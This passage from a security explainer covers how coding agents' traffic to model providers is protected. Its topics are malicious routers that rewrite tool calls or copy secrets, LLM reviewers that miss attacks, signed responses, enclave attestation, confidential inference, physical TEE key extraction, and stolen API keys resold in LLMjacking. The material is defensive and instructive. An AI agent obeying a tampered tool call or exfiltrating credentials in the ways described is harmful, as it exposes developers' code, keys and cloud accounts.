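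A second language model can also review each call if it has its own direct connection. In Fu and colleagues' tests, such reviewers stopped 39% to 64% of attacks. But the reviewers never checked edits to existing files, and in some tests more than half of the calls that one reviewer blocked were harmless.

With a transparency log, the client saves each request and response, along with a hash of the response, in a record that it can add to but not change. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident the company can use it to look up which sessions went through a bad router and which credentials to replace. The log contains each response only as the client received it, so to prove that the router changed an answer, the company also needs the provider's copy, which the provider may have already deleted.

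### Answers signed by the provider

Gates, screens and reviewers all check whether a command looks dangerous, so they can miss a tampered command that looks ordinary. A signature lets the laptop check whether the provider sent the command. The provider computes a hash of its answer and signs the hash with a private key. The laptop recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the provider's public key. The router can still read the answer, but the check fails if the router changes anything the signature covers. Email has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sender's domain signs a message before other servers pass it on.

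Even honest routers often reorder the fields in a JSON message or change its spacing, so if a signature covered the exact bytes, verification would fail on good answers. The standard by Backman and colleagues tolerates many changes to the headers of a web message, but it covers the body through a separate hash, which changes if a router reformats the JSON. Two newer proposals convert the JSON to a standard form before hashing it. Luo and colleagues' *sign-c* signs the tool calls and the reason the model stopped, but not the ordinary prose, while Guan's AEX signs the whole answer.

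Both proposals link the answer to the request. Otherwise the router could add "install `lodosh`" to the prompt, and the provider would sign the resulting command as genuine. With AEX, the laptop hashes the request it sent and compares the result with the hash the provider signed. By default, a single changed word makes the check fail. The laptop can also include a random value in each request, which helps it notice if the router sends back an old signed answer.

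For a streamed answer, AEX combines the pieces into a chain of hashes. In simplified form:

chain₀ = hash(request)

chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, hash(i, pieceᵢ))

The provider signs the final value. If piece 5 contains `lodash` and the router changes it to `lodosh`, chain₅ and every later value change, so the laptop's final value won't match the signed one. Removing or swapping pieces has the same effect. If the router cuts the stream short, the final signature never arrives, so the agent must wait for it before running the command, unless the provider has also signed an earlier point in the stream.

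Some changes are legitimate, for example when a company's gateway removes customers' names from an answer. AEX lets the gateway sign a receipt that links the original hash to the new one, and the client decides whose receipts to trust. AEX could also help explain the relays' extra tokens. The provider's token count is part of the signed answer, so a relay that inflated it would break the signature. If the relay added a hidden prompt instead, the hash of the request would change.

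A router can try to defeat either scheme by removing the signature, so the laptop must be configured in advance to reject unsigned answers from this provider. It must also get the provider's public key through a channel the router does not control. If a reseller supplies the agent software as well as the router, it can put its own key in the software. A genuine signature does not prove that a command is safe. Because *sign-c* does not cover prose, a router could still rewrite the model's advice.

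The test results are promising but limited. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, *sign-c* rejected every tampered answer and none of 694 genuine ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to a typical response time of 17.8 seconds. The experiments covered reordered fields and altered spacing, but not reassembled streams or conversion between providers' formats, which many routers perform. Guan tested AEX on one computer with a simulated provider. The biggest obstacle is that providers must take part. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls.

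### Secrets the router has already seen

No check on a response can protect the data in the request, because the router has already read `billing.js` and any passwords in it by the time the laptop receives the response. A router that only copies data leaves the response unchanged, so the response passes the gate, the screen and the signature check. Liu and colleagues caught the 17 routers that used AWS keys because they were monitoring those keys. They would not have noticed a router that saved the keys for the next year or collected only source code.

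Developers therefore have to protect secrets before they send anything. They can keep passwords out of the files and command output that the agent reads, and give any credentials it needs very narrow permissions. If they stop trusting a router, they should replace every credential that passed through it, though they cannot do the same for source code.

To hide a request from the router altogether, the laptop must encrypt it for a recipient that the router's operator does not control. An optional part of *sign-c* encrypts the request body for a gateway at the provider but leaves the model's name readable, so the router can still choose where to send the request. This again requires the provider's cooperation. Xie and colleagues avoid that requirement by having the router decrypt requests only inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment meant to keep the operator from reading or altering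 its contents.

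## Proving what software is at the other end

A valid certificate for `router.example` doesn't show which program decrypts `billing.js`. That program might forward the file untouched or save a copy first, and so far the developer has had to trust the operator about which it does. Some server processors can now produce evidence of which program they are running, and a client can check that evidence before sending anything.

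### Enclaves, measurements and attestation

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) cannot read or modify its contents. With AMD's SEV-SNP, the enclave is a whole virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host machine never receives. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

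Isolation doesn't help if the operator loads a spying program into the enclave. The processor therefore takes a *measurement*, a hash of the exact software image it loads. If the operator adds one line that saves each request, the hash changes. An *attestation* is a hardware-signed statement containing this measurement. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that each AMD chip derives its signing key from a unique secret fused into it and from its firmware versions. Certificates link that key to AMD's root key, much as they link a website's key to a certificate authority.

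The measurement is useful only if the client knows which program it belongs to. With a *reproducible build*, the same source code and instructions always produce the same image, bit for bit. An auditor can read the source, build it and publish the resulting hash. A public log of releases makes it hard for the operator to secretly give one customer a special version.

### Attested TLS, step by step

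Attested TLS connects this evidence to an encrypted connection. Suppose the developer's router runs in an enclave:

1. The laptop sends the enclave a nonce, a random value it has never used before.
2. The enclave creates a key pair and keeps the private key in its own memory.
3. The enclave gives the hardware the nonce and a hash of its public key. The hardware adds the measurement and signs all three.
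4. The enclave puts its public key and the signed statement into a certificate and presents that certificate in the TLS handshake.
5. The laptop checks that the signature leads to the hardware maker's root key, that the measurement matches the audited build, that the nonce is its own, and that the hash matches the public key in the certificate.
6. The server proves in the handshake that it holds the matching private key. Only then does the laptop send `billing.js` and its API key.

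In simplified form, the statement is

attestation = Sign_hardware(measurement, hash(public key), nonce)

The enclave signs its own certificate for this connection. Meta's clients rely on AMD's root key, which Meta builds into the app, so they don't need a public certificate authority.

### What the key and the nonce prevent

If the statement left out the public key, a dishonest operator could start the genuine enclave, pass it the laptop's nonce and receive a genuine statement with the right measurement. The operator could then attach that statement to a certificate for their own key. In this relay attack, every remaining check would pass, and the laptop would encrypt `billing.js` for the operator. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) gives the general rule that a valid TLS identity and valid attestation are "insufficient if they authenticate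 different endpoints". It also presents TLSLatch, which adds per-session attestation to existing services without changing their applications or certificates.

Without the nonce, an attacker could reuse an old attestation. The security company Trail of Bits found this fault in WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on users' messages in enclaves so that Meta cannot read them. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), someone who broke into an enclave once could have saved its attestation and TLS keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this before launch by including the random value from the client's ClientHello in every attestation, so an attestation made for one connection fails on the next.

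Xie and colleagues tested both omissions in a formal model of their attested router, using ProVerif, a program that checks protocols for attacks. Removing the key from the statement broke the proof that requests stay secret, while removing the nonce broke only the guarantees against replay. Trail of Bits rated the missing nonce a high-severity problem, which is consistent with this result because the model assumes that keys never leak from an enclave. Under that assumption, a replayed statement still leads to a key that no attacker holds. The nonce matters most once a key has leaked, because it stops a single theft from giving the attacker permanent access.

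*PRA-TLS* (2026) reports a similar check of another protocol using a different tool, Tamarin. The check showed that evidence relayed from another machine could not pass as the target's own. Such proofs cover a protocol's design but do not rule out mistakes in the code that implements it.

### AEGIS, a router that cannot read its traffic

Xie and colleagues' router, AEGIS, splits a router's usual work between an enclave and an ordinary host. The enclave decrypts requests, forwards them to the provider and returns the answers unchanged. The host, which the operator controls, handles accounts, billing and scheduling. On the laptop, a small proxy checks the attestation and holds the request until the check succeeds. With some earlier attested gateways, the client can check only after it receives the answer, and by then `billing.js` has already left the laptop.

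The operator still needs some information to run the service:

| | Operator of an ordinary router | Operator of AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, prompts and tool calls | Can read and change | Sees only ciphertext |
| Model named in the request | Can change | Cannot change |
| Destination | Can choose any server | Can choose only from a list inside the measured image |
| Customer's key for the router | Can read | Can read |
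| Provider account and its key | Chooses and holds | Chooses and holds |
| Token counts, sizes and timing | Can see | Can see |
| Whether the service works at all | Can block requests | Can block requests |

The fixed list of destinations prevents the operator from making the enclave send plaintext to `attacker.example`. In the prototype, the list has three entries, and the enclave rejects any other name.

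Four attacks succeeded against an ordinary router: rewriting a tool call, swapping a package name, making such changes only after a trigger, and copying secrets. AEGIS blocked all four, but these results are not fully independent, because each attack requires plaintext and the operator's host has none. Tests of what the host can still do are more informative. The enclave did not follow a redirect to an attacker's server, and the laptop rejected a certificate that changed after the attestation check. A recording of the host's network traffic during a live answer contained only ciphertext.

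All of this depends on the enclave's program being trustworthy, so somebody has to read its code. The part that handles plaintext is 851 lines long. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code and asked coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Ten faults are a small test, and a malicious author would try harder to hide one. The enclave also contains a base image and a toolkit outside the 851 lines, and a fault in either could expose requests too.

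For small requests, AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds. The same program added 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the enclave accounted for the other 2.0. Opening each attested session took another 12 milliseconds. An agent that made 200 small calls a day would wait just over a second longer each day. Large requests had longer delays, 52 milliseconds for 1 megabyte and 183 for 4 megabytes, because the machine has to encrypt every byte and copy it across the enclave boundary. In a test with a real provider, the first token arrived 19.5 milliseconds later than on a direct connection.

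AEGIS makes several assumptions:

- The hardware works as its maker describes, and nobody attacks it physically or extracts secrets from side effects such as timing.
- The audit of the source code was good enough.
- No certificate authority issues a false certificate for the provider, because the enclave makes the ordinary certificate check and does not pin the provider's key.
- The provider and its model are honest. The provider still reads everything, and a prompt injection in the developer's project still works.

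AEGIS also doesn't prevent traffic analysis. The operator is better placed to do it than the café owner, because they see every customer's traffic and can send their own prompts to collect training data. Padding that a provider adds to its TLS records is lost when the enclave decrypts them, but filler inside the JSON survives because the enclave copies the message byte for byte. The enclave could add padding that the operator couldn't switch off, but the prototype doesn't.

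### Running the model in protected hardware

Protecting a prompt from the provider as well requires running the model itself in protected hardware, an approach called *confidential inference*. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so an enclave on the main processor alone is not enough.

Meta describes the extra steps for NVIDIA's H100. The enclave requests an attestation from the GPU and compares it with measurements that NVIDIA publishes. If they match, the enclave sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU. Otherwise, it shuts down. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, Trail of Bits' 2025 audit, found that WhatsApp's system skipped this check, one of eight high-severity findings. Without the check, a malicious host might have connected the enclave to a GPU whose protections were off.

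Attestation also can't close two gaps in the H100, which does not encrypt its own memory or the fast NVLink connections between GPUs. Meta argues that the chip's packaging and the speed of the links make interception difficult. It is also evaluating newer hardware that can encrypt NVLink, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

Three large consumer systems now use confidential inference or something close to it:

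| System | Hardware | What outsiders can check | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips; also Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres | Apple publishes its software and lets researchers test it | Expansion to Google Cloud announced in June 2026 |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD enclaves and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs | Hashes of application software in a public ledger; outside audits | Memory across devices announced in September 2026 |
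| WhatsApp Private Processing | AMD enclaves and NVIDIA H100 GPUs | Hashes in a log run by Cloudflare; software for eligible researchers, but not models or system prompts | Incognito Chat announced in May 2026 |

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. An iPhone encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the public log, according to Apple's launch text, quoted on ComputerBase. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the move to Google's data centres, where Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. The servers with Apple's own chips keep running alongside the new ones, according to InfoQ (2026).

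Google's system requires users to trust the company more. A phone checks the attestation of the first server it contacts and relies on that server to verify the ones behind it, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). Google checks those other servers against its own internal reference values. The TPUs that run the model do not have a conventional enclave, though Google considers their protections comparable. At launch, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system but excluded the AMD enclave platform and the phone apps.

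Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google's planned long-term memory feature will store data on its servers between sessions. An enclave that stores data has to defend against rollback, in which the host replaces the current copy with an older one. If a user deletes a diagnosis on Tuesday, for example, the host could bring the diagnosis back by restoring Monday's encrypted copy, without decrypting it. AEGIS avoids this problem by keeping nothing from one request to the next.

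WhatsApp's Private Processing began with small tasks such as summarizing messages. Its newer Incognito Chat runs Muse Spark, which was Meta's flagship model at the time, according to heise online's *WhatsApp introduces "Incognito Chat" for private Meta AI conversations*. The chat can also search the web, and those searches leave the enclave. For each prompt, the model may send up to five queries of up to 100 characters each. Meta receives them in plaintext without the user's identity, but a query that names a rare illness and a small town could still help identify the user. Users can turn web search off.

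Companies can also rent the hardware for their own models. Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon were promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Google has since previewed confidential machines with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, a certificate authority, will provide independent attestation for these machines, so customers don't have to rely on Google's verification alone.

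Confidential inference can slow a service in two ways. The machine has to encrypt data that moves between the main processor and the GPU, though the slowdown is smaller when the GPU does a lot of computing for each byte it receives. Privacy rules can also rule out optimizations. Meta, for example, keeps no KV cache after a request ends, so its servers have to process the whole conversation again at every turn. If each of ten turns adds 500 tokens, the servers process 500 + 1,000 + … + 5,000 = 27,500 tokens instead of 5,000. The provider also can't read prompts to check for misuse, which makes monitoring harder.

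### Relays that hide the user's address

An insider who has broken into one enclave might try to send a particular person's requests there, which requires recognizing that person's traffic. Apple, Google and Meta all aim for *non-targetability*, meaning an attacker cannot target one user without attacking the whole system.

Suppose an insider controls one of 1,000 servers. If the insider can steer a journalist's connection to that server, they can read the journalist's next request. If the service instead assigns servers at random, without access to the user's identity, each session has a 0.1% chance of reaching the insider's server. After 100 sessions, the chance that at least one has reached it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

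*Oblivious HTTP* (OHTTP) hides who sent a request by splitting the information between two companies. In WhatsApp's version, the phone encrypts its message for Meta's gateway and sends it to a relay run by Fastly, a network company. The relay can see the phone's address but can't read the message. It removes the address and passes the message to the gateway, which decrypts the outer layer and picks an enclave. The inner layer is an attested TLS connection that only the enclave can decrypt, so the gateway sees neither the address nor the text. The relay therefore differs from the resellers in the previous section, which read everything they forward, and from a VPN, whose operator knows both the user's address and the destination.

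The gateway must still reject people who are not WhatsApp users, so the phone presents an anonymous credential, a token proving that Meta has authorized the phone without showing which user it belongs to. Google combines similar tokens with relays run by other companies.

The relay's encryption keys can undermine all this. Phones running WhatsApp originally got them from Meta, which could have given one user a unique key and recognized every request that used it. CyberInsider reports that Meta fixed this during an outside audit. Fastly now both distributes the keys and runs the relay, so Fastly and Meta together could still link addresses to connections, though they could not read the messages. For some features, the phone also connects directly once the service has chosen an enclave, and Meta may then see the phone's address. In those cases, Meta relies on random selection and limits on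 retries to prevent targeting.

### Attacks with physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with access to a server could steal an enclave's secrets. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes an attack with an interposer, a device that records what passes between the memory and the rest of the machine. The parts cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

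The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can see when a value repeats, and if they know what the enclave wrote once, they can recognize it when it is written there again. By watching a signing operation this way, an attacker can work out the key. The researchers extracted keys from fully updated machines running Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations.

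A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen prompt. The thief can run the service on an ordinary computer and sign a statement containing any measurement, public key and nonce, so every check in step 5 still passes. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protections and run AI workloads without an enclave.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel doesn't intend to issue one either, according to SC Media. That position is consistent with the chips' specifications, but it seriously weakens the promise that a customer need not trust the cloud company, because the company that owns the data centre can attach a device to its memory. Enclaves remain much stronger against a remote hacker, or an employee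 who can log in but not enter the building. The same is true of AEGIS if its operator rents machines from Amazon, as in the prototype, and cannot open them.

Services can reduce the risk by accepting only particular machines. WhatsApp originally accepted any genuine AMD chip, so an attacker could have used a key extracted from a server at home. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorized hosts in an external log, so a thief needs a key from one of Meta's own machines. Apple keeps a ledger of all the hardware in its Google Cloud fleet. For components that could leak user data, it also requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough.

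Attackers don't always need physical access. The timeline on Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a software attack on SEV-SNP from 2023, and a flaw from 2025 that let attackers load malicious code into AMD processors. Makers can fix such flaws with updates, but clients must then reject machines that lack them. WhatsApp's client checked the firmware version, but it relied on the number the firmware reported, and compromised firmware could have reported a newer one. The client now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD.

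### Genuine software that still leaks

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A program that copies every prompt can have a valid measurement, and an enclave will protect it as well as any other. Customers therefore need the source code, or at least the finished software, and someone competent to examine it. Trail of Bits found in 2025 that outsiders could not fully reproduce WhatsApp's enclave images, and wrote in 2026 that this remained difficult despite progress.

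It also matters who controls the signing keys. When Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's hardware, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys and that this limited the system's guarantees to users. Private Cloud Compute now also uses other vendors' hardware in Google's data centres, which partly answers that objection. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware makers from its threat model.

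Even audited code can be unsafe if it loads something the measurement does not cover. WhatsApp's enclaves read a configuration file after the hardware took the measurement. An insider at Meta could have added a setting called `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load an extra library into a program as it starts. The library could have logged every message while the attestation stayed valid. Meta now rejects such settings. The auditors found a similar vulnerability in the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious host could have used these tables to add a fake device with access to the enclave's memory.

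Before launch, Meta completely fixed 16 of the 28 problems Trail of Bits reported and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all of low or informational severity. The audit shows that outside review works, but also that a system designed by a large, well-funded security team can still have many faults.

Apple's system had a serious fault two years after launch. In July 2026, *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, disclosed a path traversal, a mistake that lets an attacker write files outside the folder meant for them. Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, exploited a faulty check during a server's startup to write files with the highest privileges. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that he could then redirect data connected with AI requests to his own machine. Apple paid him $150,000. A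 measurement of the affected release would have matched Apple's public log, because the mistake was in the software Apple had published. Publishing that software makes it easier for researchers to find such mistakes. Once a mistake is found, clients must refuse the old version, so Meta gives its releases expiry dates and a revocation list.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust either the hardware or the software with plaintext, because only the client could decrypt the result.

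A simple form of RSA encryption shows the idea for multiplication. To encrypt a number, the client raises it to the power 3 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The numbers 2 and 4 become 8 and 31. The server multiplies these and gets 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The client decrypts 17 by raising it to the power 7 and taking the remainder again:

17^7 mod 33 = 8 = 2 × 4

Numbers this small give no security, and a language model also needs addition and more complicated functions. Schemes that support all of these hide each value with a small error, much as ML-KEM does. The errors grow with every operation, and the server has to keep reducing them with a slow extra step before they make the answer wrong. The computation typically takes thousands of times longer, or more. Even at a thousand times longer, the 1.3-second answer from the first section would take almost 22 minutes.

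Homomorphic encryption can be practical for small calculations, such as looking up an encrypted entry in a table. For a large model, only the enclave is fast enough today, of the two. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove which model the server ran, so without a separate proof, a provider could still substitute a cheaper one.

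## Proving who is calling

The laptop can use certificates and attestation to check which server it has reached, but an ordinary TLS handshake doesn't identify the laptop to the server. In *client authentication*, the caller presents a credential that the service uses to establish which customer, program or machine is calling.

### Bearer credentials and proof of possession

A *bearer credential* works for anyone who holds a copy of it. API keys are the most common example. The caller sends the secret itself, so every machine that decrypts the request gets a copy.

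With *proof of possession*, the caller keeps a private key and uses it to create a signature, and the service checks that signature with the matching public key. The signature covers details of one connection or request, so a copied signature is of little use elsewhere. Servers already do this with the CertificateVerify message, and in the methods below, the client does the same.

If the developer sends `billing.js` and an API key through a dishonest router, the router's operator can use that key for months. The agent can limit this risk by attaching a token and a signature instead, because the signature expires within minutes.

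### What the caller sends and what the service checks

The agent puts its API key in a header of every request, and the provider looks the key up to find the account. A key of 128 random bits is too long to guess, so thieves look for copies. Anyone with a copy can do everything the key allows until someone revokes the key.

A short-lived *access token* is also a bearer credential, but it expires. In OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for such tokens, the developer logs in to an authorization server, which issues a token for the agent to present to the API. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed statements of who the caller is and when the token expires. The API can check the signature and expiry time itself, or query the authorization server to find out whether the token is still valid. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* gives an example token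 that lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. A thief who copies such a token at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average. Many agents also hold a longer-lived *refresh token*, which they use to get new access tokens without another login. A thief who copies that too can keep access for much longer.

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to a key pair. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out these steps:

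1. The agent creates a key pair and signs its request for a token.
2. The authorization server issues a token and links it to the agent's public key, for example by including a hash of that key.
3. For every API request, the agent signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The API checks that the proof comes from the key linked to the token and that its contents match the request.

In simplified form:

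proof = Sign_agent(method, URL, time, unique ID, hash(token))

A thief who copies only the token cannot sign a proof, but one who also copies a proof can replay the two together for as long as the API accepts that timestamp. The API can prevent this by storing the IDs it has seen or requiring a nonce that it issued. Replay matters more for model APIs than for most others because the proof doesn't cover the body of the request and a model API often accepts every prompt at the same URL, so a fresh stolen proof would work with any prompt. Fett and colleagues also require HTTPS, because DPoP doesn't protect the message itself.

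The proof includes the URL it was made for, so the provider rejects a proof made for `router.example`. This stops a dishonest router from reusing the proof there, but it also means that an honest router needs its own credential for the provider.

In mutual TLS, the client proves during the handshake that it holds its private key by sending a certificate and a signature, as the server does. Under the standard by Campbell and colleagues, the service can check that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and carries the name on file for the client. Alternatively, the client can register a self-signed certificate in advance, and the service checks that the certificate presented matches it. The authorization server can also put a hash of the certificate in an access token, which then works only on connections that use that certificate.

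A copied certificate is useless without its private key, but that key is often stored in an ordinary file. A thief who also copies that file can impersonate the client until the certificate expires or the service stops accepting it. DPoP keys have the same weakness. A security chip can prevent copying by signing with the key without releasing it, although malware on the client device can still use the chip to sign.

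Mutual TLS also proves the client's identity only to the machine at the other end of the connection. If a gateway decrypts the traffic, the servers behind it don't receive that proof and have to rely on the gateway to identify the caller. A company's inspection proxy breaks mutual TLS altogether because it doesn't have the client's private key. A DPoP proof travels in an HTTP header, so it can pass through the proxy.

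Programs on servers often run with no person present to log in, and a password stored in a configuration file can be stolen. *Workload identity* instead identifies a program by where and how it runs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identity, gives each program a name such as `spiffe://company.example/billing`. In a typical installation, the program requests a credential from a helper process on the same machine. The helper uses information from the operating system or cluster software to identify the program, then checks it against an administrator's rules. If the program matches, the helper issues a credential that may last only an hour and replaces it before it expires.

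The credential can be a certificate for mutual TLS or a JWT. A JWT can pass through a gateway, but it is a bearer credential. In both cases, the program needs no long-lived secret to obtain the credential. An attacker who takes over the program can still use its identity for as long as they control it, and one who takes over the whole machine may get the identity of every program on it.

| Credential | What the caller presents | What the service checks | What a thief gains from a copy |
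|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The key itself | Whether it belongs to an active account | Full use until revocation |
| Short-lived access token | The token itself | Signature or current status, and expiry | Full use until expiry |
| DPoP-bound token | The token and a new signature | Whether the right key signed for this URL and time | Nothing from the token alone; with a fresh proof, perhaps a brief replay |
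| Mutual TLS certificate | The certificate and a signature over the handshake | The signature, and the client's name or registered certificate | Nothing without the private key |
| SPIFFE certificate | The same, with a SPIFFE name | The signature, the issuing authority and the name | Nothing without the private key; with it, use until a nearby expiry |
| SPIFFE JWT | The token itself | Signature, name, intended recipient and expiry | Use at that recipient until expiry |

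### A stolen key in a valid connection

A thief with the developer's API key can open a TLS 1.3 connection to the provider with a hybrid key exchange, check the certificate and send a prompt. Every guarantee of TLS still holds, but the provider bills the developer because the header contains a valid key.

Keys can also leak after TLS has delivered them safely, for example into logs. According to its incident reports, the popular open-source gateway LiteLLM had a bug in March 2026 that could copy complete Authorization headers, including plaintext API keys, into its spending logs and traces. Anyone with access to the tracing system could have read them. Braintrust's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* describes a similar fault in the company's monitoring library, which could also record AWS secret keys and Azure tokens.

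### The trade in stolen AI access

Criminals who get hold of such credentials can run models at the owner's expense, a practice called *LLMjacking*. The security company Sysdig coined the term, and in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* it reported a tenfold rise in attackers' model requests during July 2024.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on break-ins investigated this year by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Muncaster (2026) quotes its main figures in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*: fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organizations before they cut off the attackers.

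One group of thieves now breaks in to steal AI access, and another pools and resells it through a gateway that Google calls an LLM Mixer. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what the service says are the most advanced models. One of Jet Night's suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, which left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

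That is at least 17 calls a second, at up to $2 each. Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in as much as this one victim lost in a working day. Google infers from the price that the service can only make a profit with stolen keys. A reseller could also keep prices low by swapping in a cheaper model, but investigators traced stolen keys to Jet Night. The service has also announced several outages, which were probably caused by victims revoking their keys.

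At that pace, a thief who copied a new one-hour token would still have cost the victim about $125,000 before it expired. Short token lifetimes therefore work best alongside a spending limit.

One group of attackers collected API keys from public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and tested them with requests too small to set off an alert. More often, attackers stole cloud credentials, such as service account keys or active session tokens. A stolen cloud credential is worse than a stolen API key because the thief can switch on services the victim doesn't use. Sugue (2026) notes in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that several victims were billed for AI services they had never activated.

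A thief with enough permissions can also create more credentials. A group that Google calls UNC6993 tried to generate extra API keys inside its victims' accounts, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Another attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits. A company that revokes only the key it knows about may leave the thief with others.

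These cases were serious enough for the victims to call in Mandiant, so they don't show what a typical theft costs. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who found $25,000 of unauthorized use on a bill in April. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that many providers set no limit on tokens and bill only at the end of a cycle, so owners may notice a theft late.

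### Gateways that accepted an example key

A gateway's administrator key is more valuable than an ordinary API key because the gateway holds keys for every provider it uses. In February 2026, the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of them accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide or required no authentication.

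The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that 294 gateways accepted the key, for two different reasons. On 191 of them, the operator had set no key, so any value would have worked. The other 103, about 3.4% of the exposed gateways, still used the example key. An administrator can read the stored provider keys and see all prompts and replies. In Wiz's tests, administrator access also led to the cloud credentials of the underlying machine.

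In LiteLLM, the key was both the administrator's credential and the switch that turned authentication on, so before version 1.82.0, a gateway that started without a key treated every caller as an administrator. A safer design would refuse to start without a key. Wiz also found that when a credential failed the check, the part of LiteLLM that connects models to tools continued with an empty identity instead of refusing the request. LiteLLM has fixed both flaws, but attackers have used the second against real servers.

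The share of careless operators may have changed since February. An August scan found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz believes most were decoys or test systems, so the two scans can't be compared. Some of the February gateways may also have been decoys. The sample also leaves out gateways on private networks, where the same mistake is harder to exploit. Operators can fix the mistake in a minute by setting a long random key, without an upgrade.

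### A key that LiteLLM removed but never revoked

LiteLLM's own developers made a different mistake with a key, and it reached their users. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May 2026 | A developer publishes a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. The team soon removes the file and marks the key for revocation, but nobody revokes it |
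| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the platform and takes a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization |
| After 10 October | The attacker uses that token to steal two engineers' tokens and others |
| 21 October, 11:40 UTC | LiteLLM's release system publishes version 1.107.0 with malicious code |
| 21 October, 13:23 UTC | LiteLLM freezes the release on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages |

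The key still worked after 136 days. Removing the file did not disable it, so anyone who had already copied the file could still use the key.

The malicious release collected credentials from the machines that installed it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this count doesn't show how many victims there were. By 26 October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach. But the attacker did collect working credentials, and within about four and a half hours of the upload was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models the accounts could use.

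SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, also traces an earlier compromise of LiteLLM, in March, to a credential that someone had rotated but not fully revoked. After that compromise, LiteLLM tightened its release process and stopped using long-lived credentials to publish its packages. But anyone with the owner's GitHub token could still change the release process itself. The attacker pointed the process at malicious code, started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

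Approval normally required a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier that week to publish more often. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch the rule off anyway.

Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored signing key, so attackers have one fewer secret to steal. This change probably wouldn't have stopped the October attack, in which the company's own system built and signed the malicious version.

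### Agents that hunt for open model servers

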